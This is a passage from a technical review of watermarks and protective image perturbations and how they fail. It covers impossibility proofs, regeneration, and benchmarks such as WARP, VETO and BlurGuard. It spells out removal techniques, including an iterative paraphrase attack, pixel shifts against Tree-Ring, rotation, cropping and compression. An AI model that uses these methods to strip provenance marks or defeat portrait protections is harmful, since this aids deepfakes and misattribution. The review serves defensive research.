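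The proof requires so much noise because it covers an ideal detector that has exact copies of both the marked and the unmarked picture. Real detectors have less information, and in experiments Zhao and colleagues removed several watermarks while keeping the pictures close to the originals. The theorem therefore guarantees removal at some noise level, but it doesn't explain why the mild settings used in practice succeed.

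The proof's guarantee is also weaker for watermarks that change the picture's content instead of adding faint noise. Tree-Ring, for example, alters an image generator's random starting point, so the marked picture may differ visibly from the unmarked one while showing a similar scene. Δ is then large, so the attacker needs more noise. Zhao and colleagues recommend such semantic watermarks, though they concede that the mark becomes somewhat visible.

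In *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning*, Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to people who use AI editors without intending to remove a watermark. Many editors also add noise to a picture's numerical code and then rebuild the picture. Gu and colleagues argue that as the edit gets stronger, the edited picture's information about a pixel-level watermark falls toward zero. They support this partly with a signal-to-noise ratio averaged over all the numbers in the code.

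The watermark may still be detectable when the average is low, because a detector can add up many weak traces, as the green-list test does. Stable Diffusion's code for a 512 by 512 pixel picture has 16,384 numbers. Even if the watermark's energy is only 1% of the noise's, an ideal detector could separate marked from unmarked codes by about 12.8 standard deviations (√(0.01 × 16,384)). The paper's result tables are hypothetical, so the paper offers a plausible mechanism for accidental removal but no evidence of how often it happens.

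### The impossibility of strong watermarks

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives the broadest negative result. It calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly reducing quality, and weak if it only has to resist a specified set of changes. Under two assumptions, the paper proves that strong watermarks can't exist, even when the attacker doesn't have the secret key or know which scheme the provider uses.

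The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a text or picture is still a good response to the original request. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that checking a response is usually no harder than producing it. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that sometimes preserve quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good response to any other.

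The attack then works as follows:

1. Start with the watermarked response.
2. Make a small random change, such as replacing a short run of words.
3. Keep the change if the quality is at least as good as at the start; otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the result no longer depends on the starting point.

By then the attacker effectively has a random good response that is independent of the secret key, so the detector flags it at no more than its false positive rate. The provider can't prevent this by allowing fewer good responses, because watermarking also requires many acceptable responses to choose from. If a request has only one correct answer, such as the solution to a set of linear equations in a fixed format, the attack fails, but the provider can't watermark the answer either.

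Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three text watermarks, including the green-list scheme, and lowered the average scores below the usual detection thresholds with a small loss of quality. But the attack is much more complex than a simple transformation because it needs many rounds of changing and checking the text. The proof does not establish how many rounds a real essay would take.

The attack also doesn't preserve meaning. Quality here means how well the response answers the request, so a different essay that would earn the same grade counts as a success. That suits a student who wants any passable essay, but not someone who needs to keep a particular argument or the details of a particular photograph. The quality requirement can also make the attack less likely to succeed. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which revisits the theorem, calculates that aiming for median quality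 cuts the attacker's chance of success to roughly half of the maximum.

### The argument from human vision

Unlike the results above, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' human-vision argument against protective perturbations does not require a limit on the noise or a model of the attacker. It applies to any protection that leaves the picture recognizable, including future ones.

This argument doesn't guarantee a useful recovery, though. A person could repaint a protected photograph by eye, but that would remove much of the detail a forger needs along with the noise. It does give a reason to expect protections to become less effective over time, because noise that misleads one encoder may not mislead a later one that responds to pictures more as people do.

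The argument has a different consequence for watermarks because they don't stop anyone from using the content. The attacker has to reproduce the content without the mark, not recover it. A person who understands a paragraph can do that by rewriting it in their own words.

### What the proofs leave open

These results don't establish whether a particular simple operation defeats a particular scheme. The impossibility theorem rules out a watermark that survives every quality-preserving attack, but it allows weak watermarks that survive JPEG compression, cropping and a limited number of word changes. Zhang and colleagues say that a watermark may be able to resist erasure if the attacker can make only limited changes. A provider's promise that its watermark survives screenshots therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

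A developer can predict how some operations will affect the signal before running any test. The JPEG table determines which coefficients will be rounded to zero, and the z formula gives how long a text must be to remain detectable with 40% of its signal. How much signal an ordinary rewording leaves and how an image editor responds to half-erased noise are uncertain, because they depend on people and models.

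Paraphrase is especially hard to analyze in theory because, as *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes, researchers have no agreed formal definition of a change that preserves meaning. Without one, nobody can prove that a watermark survives every faithful rewording. *VOW*, which presents a green-list scheme that lets an organization check its own texts without showing them to the AI provider, therefore measures robustness by experiment. Paraphrasing substantially weakened every scheme tested.

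How much quality is lost is also an open question. Zhao and colleagues measure distance from the original picture, and Zhang and colleagues use a single score for how well a response fits the request. Neither method measures whether a face is still recognizable after regeneration or whether a reworded contract still means the same thing. Those losses determine whether the altered content is useful to the person who wanted the protection removed.

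## Controlled comparisons of image protections

When a single protection fails a retest, the cause may be the protection itself, the picture or the operation the researcher chose. Researchers can separate these causes by testing several protections with the same operations on the same pictures. They have done this for protections against face recognition, the training of image classifiers, the copying of art styles and, most recently, AI editing of portraits.

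### Early comparisons

In 2021, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the face cloaks Fawkes and LowKey side by side. They found that a company could overcome the cloaks by waiting for a better recognition model, or by running the public cloaking tools on other photographs and training a model to cope with the noise. The second method is an adaptive attack because it uses the defense itself. Waiting is as easy as saving a JPEG, but it wouldn't count as an input transformation because it doesn't change any picture.

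Simple transformations did defeat a related group of schemes called "unlearnable" images. The publisher of a picture collection adds noise that ties each category to a meaningless pattern. A model trained on the collection learns the pattern instead of the objects, and then fails on ordinary pictures. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, tested 12 such schemes by compressing the pictures as JPEGs or converting them to grayscale before training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories, accuracy recovered to about 82% on average, compared with the roughly 95% that models trained on clean pictures usually reach. JPEG compression worked better against noise in the fine detail, and grayscale against noise in broad patches of color. A trainer who doesn't know which kind of noise is present can try both and keep the more accurate model. The trainer also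 doesn't need the pictures to look good, so heavy processing is less of a drawback than it would be for an art forger.

In the user study by Hönig and colleagues, participants compared two forgeries in the same style. One came from an image generator trained on unprotected art, and the other from a generator trained on art that the researchers had protected with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth and then cleaned. If cleaning removed the protection completely, participants would prefer each forgery about half the time, so a 50% preference rate for the second forgery counts as full success for the forger. With the strongest cleaning method, the median rate was above 40% for each of the three tools.

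That method is a form of regeneration that adds random noise to a picture before enlarging it. Pleimling and colleagues explain that the enlarging program leaves protective noise in place when used alone. But its developers trained it on pictures with random noise added, so adding such noise first causes it to clean the whole picture.

### Eight portrait protections under ordinary processing

*Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* tests eight protections using 100 faces from CelebA-HQ, a standard collection of celebrity portraits. It tests four against AI editors that change a face, for example by adding sunglasses, and the other four against Hallo, a program that turns one portrait and a sound recording into a video of the person speaking. The researchers saved each protected portrait as a JPEG at quality 75, shrank it to half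 size, or did both in that order. They then compared the edit or video with the one made from the unprotected portrait. The table gives the structural similarity between the two, so the closer a score is to 1, the less effect the protection had.

| Protection | Misuse tested | No processing | JPEG only | Half size only | JPEG, then half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | Face editing | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
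| FaceLock | Face editing | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Anti-Forgery | Face editing | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| FaceShield | Face editing | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| AdvDM(−) | Talking video | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Mist | Talking video | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| PhotoGuard | Talking video | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Silencer-I | Talking video | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

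The transformations weakened some protections far more than others. DF-RAP is designed to survive the compression that social networks apply, and it kept part of its effect under JPEG, but shrinking the portrait removed most of what remained. FaceLock started from almost the same score, but compression alone had no effect on it, and the full sequence of transformations raised its score by only 0.08.

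The portrait study attributes the damage to the sequence of operations, which earlier tests had mostly ignored, but its figures suggest that resizing mattered more. The sequence did more damage than the stronger single operation for five of the eight protections, by at most 0.03. For FaceLock, shrinking alone did slightly more harm than compressing the image before shrinking it. DF-RAP therefore failed mainly because it was prepared for one operation and the portraits underwent another. *PREEMPT* also found that cropping with resizing did more harm than compression.

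The tables lack one useful control, which is unprotected portraits compressed and shrunk in the same way before editing. Shrinking a picture may change the edit somewhat even if the picture was never protected, so the highest score an attacker could achieve is probably below 1.

A purification program in the same study gives a rough idea of that ceiling. It combines compression and shrinking with ready-made programs that restore faces and backgrounds. On the talking videos, it reached 0.73 for AdvDM(−) and 0.71 for Silencer-I, barely above the 0.71 and 0.70 from compression and shrinking alone. Compression and shrinking had therefore removed nearly all of the protection that the program could remove, at least by this measure. For FaceLock, the program reached 0.71, compared with 0.60 for compression and shrinking, so those two operations had left some of the protection in place.

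DF-RAP can fairly be called broken, because it was intended for use on social networks, and after two operations common there, edits of protected portraits closely resembled edits of unprotected ones. Silencer-I also lost its intended effect. It was designed to stop the mouth from following the sound, but a standard score for how well lips match the audio rose from 4.1 to 6.8, level with the other three schemes.

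AdvDM(−), Mist and PhotoGuard also did badly. The error in lip movement fell from between 18 and 20 to about 10, close to the level the purification program reached. These are general-purpose schemes that the researchers borrowed for this task, and PhotoGuard's inventors had made claims about image editing, not talking videos. The result is a good reason not to rely on these schemes for portraits, but it doesn't contradict their inventors' claims.

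"Weakened" describes FaceLock accurately. Anti-Forgery and FaceShield are harder to judge because their structural similarity scores were already 0.84 and 0.87 before any processing. Either they gave little protection, or structural similarity doesn't capture the protection they gave. There is some evidence for the second explanation in FaceShield's case. After purification, its edits scored 0.93 on structural similarity but only 0.63 on a measure of whether the face still belongs to the same person. FaceLock's edits scored lower on structure (0.71) and higher on identity (0.78). An edit that keeps a portrait's layout but no longer looks like the same person would still be a success for someone trying to avoid a convincing fake.

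The face-editing schemes were also tested against different editors. DF-RAP and Anti-Forgery were tested against StarGAN, an older program that changes attributes such as hair color, while FaceLock and FaceShield were tested against newer diffusion-based editors. FaceLock's better result may therefore be partly due to the editor used. The four talking-video schemes were all tested against Hallo, so their scores are directly comparable.

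### Regeneration with ready-made models

Pleimling and colleagues tested six schemes in their eight case studies of regeneration. Two protect pictures against misuse, and the other four hide a signal for later detection. The table gives the main results next to the simple operations the researchers tried on the same schemes.

| Scheme | Purpose | Measure | Before | Simple operation | Regeneration |
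|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Prevent face manipulation | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0% | 63% (smoothing) | 78% |
| Mist | Prevent style copying | Forgeries with Van Gogh among a classifier's top three guesses | 1% | — | 75% |
| SIREN | Reveal training on an artist's pictures | Generated pictures traced to the source | 100% | — | 2% |
| PRC | Watermark | Marks detected | 100% | 100% (smoothing) | 26% |
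| VINE | Watermark | Marks detected | 100% | 7% (slight crop) | 88% |
| Tree-Ring | Watermark | Marks detected | 100% | — | 68% |

Regeneration weakened all six schemes, but it wasn't always the most effective method. It removed most PRC watermarks, which smoothing left intact, but barely affected VINE watermarks, which a slight crop destroyed. Smoothing alone removed most of UnGANable's protection.

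UnGANable's figure of 78% also depends on choosing the best of eight instructions for Stable Diffusion 3, the image model used. Across all eight, the rate ranged from 63% to 78% and averaged 69%, so regeneration with a typical instruction was only slightly better than smoothing. The starting rate was 0% partly because the researchers first discarded the faces that UnGANable had failed to protect.

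The evidence on Mist is incomplete, despite the jump from 1% to 75%. It comes from 19 Van Gogh pictures, and the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4% of the forgeries. The published comparison doesn't include forgeries made from unprotected art, so there is no baseline for the 75%.

In a second test of Mist, participants compared AI-generated pictures of cats. They showed no significant preference between pictures made from unprotected originals and pictures made from Mist-protected copies. If Mist had little visible effect, this test can't measure how much of that effect GPT-4o, OpenAI's image model, removed by regenerating the protected copies. Participants did rate pictures made from the regenerated copies as more fitting than pictures made from unprotected originals in more than 80% of the pairs, so regeneration may give a copyist better material than the original.

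The researchers also tried to strengthen UnGANable by running a regeneration model inside its procedure, so that the protective noise would adapt to that model. They repeated the test on 17 pictures that regeneration had previously stripped of protection, and only about one in six stayed protected.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* uses a more specialized form of regeneration, with cleaning programs trained for the purpose on public pictures alone, without protected examples or details of the defenses. It tests them against PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist, SDS, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint over 2,100 edits. The better program brought the edits 3 to 6 decibels closer to those of unprotected pictures, cutting the average squared error to between a half and a quarter of its previous value. The paper's explanation is that the defender fits the noise to one model, while the attacker rebuilds the picture with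 a different one. A protection could therefore fail even without deliberate cleaning, if someone edits the picture with a model that the noise was not fitted to.

A more elaborate method can also fail where a simple one succeeds. GridPure cuts a picture into overlapping tiles and rebuilds each one with a diffusion model. In the portrait study it took about seven minutes per picture, but raised DF-RAP's score only from 0.51 to 0.56. Compressing and shrinking the same portraits raised it to 0.88, exposing a weakness in DF-RAP that testing with GridPure alone would not have revealed.

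### Blurring the noise

The most direct response to these failures is to build noise that survives processing. Photographs divide their energy between broad patterns and fine detail in a regular way. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) observed in *BlurGuard* that most protective noise stands out because it disturbs this regularity in the fine detail, where JPEG and other cleaning methods remove the most.

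BlurGuard first divides a picture into regions, such as an animal and the grass behind it. It learns how much to blur the protective noise in each region so that the whole picture keeps a natural balance of broad and fine detail. Then it adjusts the blurred noise to disrupt an AI editor. It blurs only the noise, so the photograph stays sharp.

Kim and colleagues tested BlurGuard against seven cleaning methods, ranging from JPEG compression to several kinds of regeneration. For each picture, they recorded the lowest protection left by any of the seven. This is a much stricter test than averaging over the methods, and it is close to the per-picture counting that Carlini and colleagues recommend. But the worst-case score covers both JPEG and much stronger methods, so it doesn't show how well BlurGuard withstands simple operations alone.

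The main measure is FID, a statistical distance between edits of protected pictures and edits of unprotected ones. Higher values mean stronger protection. BlurGuard kept 93% of its original score after the most damaging cleaning method, while four competitors kept 38% to 48% of theirs. However, BlurGuard started with by far the lowest score.

| Scheme | FID before cleaning | FID after the worst cleaning method | Share kept |
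|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| SDS | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |

BlurGuard led the runner-up by about 10% in remaining protection, which is what matters to a person who publishes a picture. Its noise was also less visible on these pictures than its competitors' noise. When the researchers built the protections for newer image models, the lead shrank to 6% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1% on FLUX.1. The lead was larger, at 22%, for edits that replace part of a picture. Mist protected better than BlurGuard against the copying of an art style.

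The best result came from applying BlurGuard's blurring to Mist, which raised Mist's worst-case score from 91 to 138. This is good evidence that the technique can help an existing scheme. The small differences are less reliable because the main test used only 80 pictures, and Pleimling and colleagues avoided FID even with 500 because it is biased in small samples. The scores also combine the effects of the remaining protection with changes that the cleaning itself makes to a picture.

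### Rehearsing the transformations

In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of simple operations on a new scheme, which was their own. VETO adds noise that prevents an AI editor from picking out the relevant parts of the source picture, so the editor can't carry the person or object into the new image. The researchers built it for current editors whose models anyone can download, including FLUX.2. They compared it with DeContext, a 2025 scheme that makes the editor attend less to the source picture as a whole.

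The researchers used 300 editing tasks, and an AI model judged whether each edit had carried out the request while keeping the source recognizable. Before any transformation, VETO cut the success rate from 81% to 3%. The researchers then applied a slight off-center crop, a resize to 83% of the original size and back, a rotation of about 8 degrees, and JPEG compression at quality 71. They also combined compression with resizing to imitate social media.

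The next table gives the edit success rate for protected pictures as a percentage of the rate for unprotected pictures after the same operation. At 100%, the protection has no effect. The portrait test lacked this comparison with unprotected pictures. The number in parentheses is the most the noise may change a color value, out of 255. "Visible change" is a standard score of how different the protected picture looks, where 0 means no difference.

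| Scheme | Visible change | Untouched | Crop | Resize | Rotation | JPEG | JPEG, then resize | GridPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VETO (4) | 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 99% | 102% | 98% |
| VETO (8), hardened | 0.19 | 3% | 30% | 9% | 35% | 49% | 55% | 94% |
| VETO (16), hardened | 0.42 | 2% | 10% | 2% | 11% | 10% | 16% | 53% |
| DeContext (32) | 0.22 | 39% | 75% | 61% | 62% | 82% | 81% | 89% |
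| DeContext (32), hardened | 0.27 | 36% | 42% | 38% | 39% | 43% | 50% | 67% |

The first row shows the setting used for VETO's main results on FLUX.2. Every simple operation removed almost all of the protection, so this version is broken by any reasonable threshold. Even a small rotation was enough, although PhotoGuard's protection survived rotation in its 2023 retest. The VETO paper acknowledges that cropping or compression "can substantially weaken the protection", but that wording understates the effect, since the success rate returns to 96% or 99% of normal.

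The hardened versions use expectation over transformation. At each step, the program creates a random crop, resized copy, rotation and JPEG of the picture, then adjusts the noise to work on all four and on the untransformed picture. At a noise limit of 8, this made VETO much more resistant to single operations, especially resizing. At a limit of 16, edits succeeded only 2% to 11% as often as on unprotected pictures.

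This is the clearest evidence that a developer can fix the weakness, but the test conditions favored the program. The crop, rotation, resizing and compression all fell within the ranges it had been prepared for. It had not been prepared for compression and resizing combined, and after that combination, edits succeeded 55% as often as normal against the version with a limit of 8. GridPure, which was also new to the program, removed nearly all of that version's protection and about half of the stronger version's.

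Hardening the protection makes the picture look worse. The visible-change score rises from 0.05 for the plain version to 0.42 for the strongest hardened one. A photographer might accept that for a sensitive picture but not for a portfolio. The trade-off is smaller for DeContext, because hardening it changed the pictures' appearance only slightly. But even when the protected files had not been altered, edits succeeded more than a third as often as they did on unprotected pictures.

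Grebe and colleagues also applied BlurGuard's blurring to both schemes. On VETO with a limit of 8, it cut edit success after resizing from 91% to 9% of normal, but only from 94% to 87% after JPEG compression. On DeContext, it removed most of the protection, raising edit success on protected files that hadn't been processed from 39% to 88%. These tests used a different editor from BlurGuard's own and don't refute its results, but they show that a method that makes one scheme more robust may weaken another.

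Other developers have designed their noise specifically to survive JPEG compression. *DCT-Shield* (2025) changes the coefficients that JPEG software stores, so that compression tends to preserve the noise. The paper reports protection similar to that of earlier schemes, with fewer visible flaws. *MetaCloak-JPEG* is designed around the compression that social networks apply. Both may still be vulnerable to resizing, since DF-RAP resisted compression but had little resistance to resizing.

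### Detecting the cleaning instead

Another approach is to hide a message in the image that cleaning would damage, so that the damage reveals the tampering. Li, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, designed this approach for online services that learn a person's face from a few photographs and generate new pictures of them. The program represents each block of a photograph as a set of wave patterns, much as JPEG does, and randomly divides their coefficients into two groups. One group carries protective noise and the other carries the hidden message. Because every pixel depends on all the coefficients in its block, an attacker can't easily remove the noise without damaging the message.

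The service checks the message before it accepts a photograph and refuses the request if the message is damaged, so it helps that the message is fragile. If the message is intact, the protective noise is intact too and should spoil the generated pictures. Li and colleagues report a 100% protection success rate against cleaning, whereas existing protections lost effectiveness.

The result depends on the service's cooperation, and the inventors concede that an attacker can still generate pictures on a personal computer. They also count a refusal as a success, which suits the owner of a stolen photograph but may not suit other customers. Ordinary compression could damage the message just as deliberate cleaning does, so a service might turn away people who upload their own pictures after downloading them from social media. A detector would presumably also read random bits from photographs that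 never carried a message, as it would from a thoroughly cleaned one. A service that accepts such photographs lets through attackers who erase the message completely, while one that refuses them has to turn away every customer who hasn't registered their pictures first.

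## Benchmarks of image watermarks

Researchers have compared image watermarks on a larger scale than protective perturbations. A rebuttal, such as the retest of PhotoGuard, shows that one operation can defeat one scheme. In a benchmark, researchers test many schemes using the same operations, images and detection threshold. The results show how common failure is and include the schemes that survive, which case reports rarely cover.

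### WAVES and the removal contest

An, Ding and colleagues (2024) built *WAVES* because earlier robustness tests were hard to compare. They list six earlier papers, which tried between 2 and 12 attacks each. Three measured the share of message bits that a decoder read correctly, two measured the TPR at a 1% FPR, and one measured AUROC. None tested detection and image quality together over a range of attack strengths. WAVES uses 26 attacks and a stricter FPR of 0.1%, but it tests only three watermarks.

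StegaStamp adds its mark to a finished picture, Stable Signature builds it into the image generator's decoder, and Tree-Ring hides a pattern of rings in the generator's random starting point. Regeneration erased Stable Signature's mark completely and made Tree-Ring's much harder to detect, but affected StegaStamp's only mildly. The Tree-Ring result contradicted Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the watermark resists regeneration.

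WAVES inspired *Erasing the Invisible* (2024), a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which teams tried to remove watermarks without spoiling the pictures. The teams knew which watermarking schemes the organizers had used in only one of the two tracks. According to *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025), the top five teams in both tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of images on average.

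That figure is weak evidence about simple transformations, because the best entries were much more elaborate. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) describe their winning entry in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*. They trained a program to remove StegaStamp watermarks, sorted the images watermarked by unknown schemes by their visible traces, and tuned a regeneration method for each group. Teams could also check their scores up to five times a day.

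Shamshad and colleagues used a much simpler method against Tree-Ring, disrupting the mark by shifting the picture sideways by a few pixels. Half of the 300 pictures in that track carried a Tree-Ring mark, and the detector still flagged 3.7% of the 300, or about 11 pictures. Even if all 11 were Tree-Ring pictures, at most about 7% of the Tree-Ring marks survived. The attack took some tuning, since Shamshad and colleagues knew the scheme and chose the size of the shift by experiment. But trimming a thin strip from one edge also shifts the rest of the picture within its frame, so ordinary cropping might do similar damage.

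### WARP

WARP, by Abud and colleagues, is the largest benchmark. It tests 32 watermarks on 1,000 photographs from the COCO dataset and 1,000 AI-generated pictures from the DiffusionDB dataset. Twenty-six of the watermarks are "post-hoc" schemes, which mark a finished picture, and six are built into an image generator. Abud and colleagues used the inventors' released models without retraining them and set the detection threshold at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

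Many modern watermarks tolerated moderate JPEG compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. Rotation by 30 degrees was the most damaging geometric change and defeated schemes that had easily withstood compression, noise and moderate cropping. Older schemes that hide the message in an image's frequency components did badly under most attacks beyond mild compression.

An attacker can rotate an image by 30 degrees without knowing anything about the watermark, so the rotation result shows an exploitable weakness. Rotations that large are rare in ordinary use, however. Someone straightening a horizon turns the picture by only a few degrees, and the result does not show that this would erase the same watermarks.

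Regeneration did the most damage overall, as expected from the proof by Zhao and colleagues. Rebuilding a picture with FLUX, an image generator, almost completely removed most post-hoc marks. Some built-in schemes, especially Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, survived much better. But these schemes can't mark an existing picture, so they are of no use to a photographer or a news agency.

Abud and colleagues also repeated the test of 24 post-hoc schemes on five image collections. Averaged over schemes and attacks, the TPR was 59% for the smallest images (299 by 299 pixels) and 73% for the largest (about 2,040 by 1,300). Only about a third of the listed attacks are ordinary distortions, so these averages don't measure how well the schemes withstand simple transformations.

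Picture size mattered most for compression. After JPEG compression at quality 50, decoders misread 20% of message bits in the smallest pictures but only 7% in the largest. Most decoders shrink a picture to between 224 and 512 pixels before reading it, which averages out much of the compression error in a large picture. Regeneration replaces the content, so the share of misread bits fell only from 37% in the smallest pictures to 31% in the largest (guessing would give 50%). A developer who tests only high-resolution photographs may therefore overestimate how well watermarks in thumbnails survive compression.

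StegaStamp and Robust-Wide were the most robust post-hoc schemes, misreading between 8% and 11% of bits on average in every collection. StegaStamp's mark was also among the most visible. InvisMark's mark was the hardest to see, but even light JPEG compression sharply increased its errors.

WARP also tests adding a second watermark, which earlier benchmarks left out. Most marks survived when a different post-hoc scheme added the second mark, but a second mark from the same scheme usually erased the first. Two companies using the same scheme could therefore overwrite each other's marks without meaning to. Schemes with a secret key can avoid this if the companies use different keys.

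### The false-positive rate decides what counts as robust

The share of wrong bits a watermark can tolerate depends on the false positive rate (FPR) and increases with the length of its message. At WARP's FPR of 0.01%, a 30-bit message must match in at least 26 bits, so it can have up to 4 wrong bits (13%), while a 256-bit message can have about 97 (38%).

The measured robustness of HiDDeN, an early 30-bit neural watermark, depends heavily on the chosen false positive rate (FPR). Averaged over WARP's attacks, its true positive rate on the same watermarked images is 82% at an FPR of 10% and 1% at an FPR of one in 100 million. A developer could make HiDDeN look robust by reporting only the 82%, without its FPR.

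Abud and colleagues tested the coin-toss assumption behind WARP's thresholds on one scheme, TrustMark, using 100,000 unmarked photographs. The bits were not perfectly independent, but the calculated and measured TPRs differed only slightly. The paper doesn't describe the same check for the other schemes.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, examined false alarms more closely. They focused on services that attach a signed record of origin to a picture. Re-encoding or a screenshot strips the record, and a watermark can help a service find it again. They tested 12 schemes at various strengths, 25 configurations in all, on 85 images. They put each marked image through 14 routine operations from the benchmark's list of 32, which also covers audio and video.

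| Operation | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 1 of 25 |
| Resizing, mild blur or a 20% change in brightness | None of the 18 that met the benchmark's overall standard |
| Crop keeping the central 70% of each side | At least 10 of 25 |
| Crop keeping the central 50% of each side | At least 13 of 25 |

In the JPEG row, a configuration failed if its decoder no longer recognized the expected message in most images. One configuration failed by this measure, and six failed under the benchmark's stricter rule, which requires 95% of bits to be correct both overall and in every image collection.

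All ten TrustMark configurations fail under both crops, and all three Video Seal configurations also fail under the tighter one. The tighter crop therefore breaks 52% of configurations but only five of the 12 schemes (42%), because several configurations are the same scheme at different strengths.

The tighter crop also shows why bit accuracy alone can mislead. WAM, which has a 32-bit message, kept 96% of its bits, while PixelSeal, which has 256 bits, kept 83%. To detect the watermark, Kazempourradi and colleagues require 30 matching bits for WAM and 167 for PixelSeal. WAM averaged about 31 matches and PixelSeal about 211, so PixelSeal had the larger margin despite losing a larger share of its bits.

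TrustMark's own detector had the most serious false-alarm problem. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran it on untouched, compressed, shrunk and cropped versions of 85 unmarked images. Depending on the TrustMark variant, 5 to 13 of the images (5.9% to 15.3%) had at least one version in which the detector reported a watermark. The detector applies error correction to the message and reports a watermark whenever the result is a valid code. Random bits from an unmarked image are sometimes close enough to a valid code to be corrected into one.

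The lowest false positive rate (FPR) among the variants was 2.1% for a single check. Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, of which 10,000 carry a mark, and the detector finds every mark. It will also report marks on about 20,000 unmarked pictures, so two out of three reports will be wrong. An FPR of 0.01% would produce about 99 false reports. A false report can attach someone else's record of origin to a picture, so a mark that survives compression is of little value if the detector also reports marks on unmarked pictures.

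The remedy is to check for a particular message instead of any valid one. When Kazempourradi and colleagues required 74 of TrustMark's 100 bits to match the expected message, they found no false matches in 85 images, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 4.2%. Showing by observation alone that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,688 unmarked images. The rate they give, less than one in a million, therefore again rests on the coin-toss calculation.

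The remedy also requires the service to know which message to expect. If it must compare a picture with every message in a registry, each comparison adds a chance of a false match. With a million registered messages, limiting false matches to one in a million per comparison no longer guarantees a low false-match rate per picture.

### Why training on distortions helped

Most recent post-hoc watermarks come from two neural networks trained together. An encoder hides a message in a picture, the training program distorts the picture at random, and a decoder tries to read the message. The program then adjusts both networks to reduce errors. The encoder learns to put the message where distortions do less damage, and the decoder learns to read what remains. The hardened version of VETO's protective noise also relies on exposure to distortions in advance.

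Training a watermark to survive JPEG compression requires calculating how small changes in the encoder would affect the decoder's errors, but JPEG's rounding hides the effect of most small changes. One scheme, MBRS, therefore alternates during training among real JPEG compression, a smooth imitation of it and no distortion. The imitation gives the encoder usable feedback, and the real compression keeps the training realistic.

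Abud and colleagues credit this kind of training for much of the progress since the older schemes, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment because newer schemes also have larger networks and other improvements. An untrained scheme can also survive compression. In the test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the older scheme DWT-DCT-SVD kept 97% of its bits after JPEG compression at quality 75, although its close relative DWT-DCT fell to 52%, which is close to random guessing.

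*Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (2024) introduced W-Bench, which tests 11 watermarks against four kinds of editing with generative models. The researchers studied how editing changes the mix of coarse and fine detail in an image, then imitated those changes while training their own watermark, VINE. VINE outperformed earlier watermarks on W-Bench but remained weak when a model turned the marked image into a video.

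Robustness may require training both the encoder and the decoder with distortions. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) froze an encoder that had never seen any distortion and trained only the decoder on compressed images. At JPEG quality 75, within the training range, the decoder's error rate rose from 29% to 40%. They attribute this to the encoder having put the message in fine detail that compression discards, so that no decoder could recover it. They tested only one design, which writes each part of the message into its own square of the image. Video Seal reports that extra training for the decoder did help, but its encoder and decoder had first been trained together.

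### Why geometry remains hard

Compression weakens a watermark but doesn't move it. Cropping, resizing and rotation can move a still-strong signal away from the positions the decoder reads, which engineers call a loss of synchronization.

Bistroń and Piotrowski separated the two effects by comparing operations that change the pixels by a similar amount overall. The table gives their results for a 64-bit message. A higher similarity score means a milder change, and an error rate of 50% of bits is no better than guessing.

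| Operation | Does the message stay in place? | Similarity to the marked picture (decibels) | Bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the brightness | Yes | 12.2 | 0.01% |
| Cropping to half the area and enlarging | No | 12.2 | 49% |
| Blacking out a fifth of the picture | Yes, apart from the lost part | 18.7 | 9% |
| Shrinking to 70% | No | 29.4 | 47% |

Halving the brightness changed the pixels as much as cropping did, but only cropping destroyed the watermark's message. Shrinking the image changed the pixels least but did almost as much damage as cropping. When a fifth of the image was blacked out, the decoder read the bits stored there no better than chance and got about half of them wrong. This predicts an overall error rate of 10%, close to the measured 9%.

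Larger squares let a message survive more movement. Rotating a picture of 256 by 256 pixels by 10 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about 22 pixels. With 64 bits, each square is 32 pixels wide, so many squares still overlap their old positions, and the decoder misread 22% of bits. With 1,024 bits, each square is only 8 pixels wide, and the decoder misread 49%. A 5-degree rotation moves the middle of each edge by about 11 pixels, and the decoder misread only 2% of the 64-bit message. This supports the view that straightening a picture slightly may be harmless even though a 30-degree rotation is not, at least for short messages of this design.

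Training the decoder on rotated pictures barely helped. At 5 degrees, the error rate fell from 2.1% to 1.8%, and at 30 degrees the decoder still did no better than chance. Rotation moves the message but leaves it intact, so the obvious remedy is to rotate the picture back before decoding.

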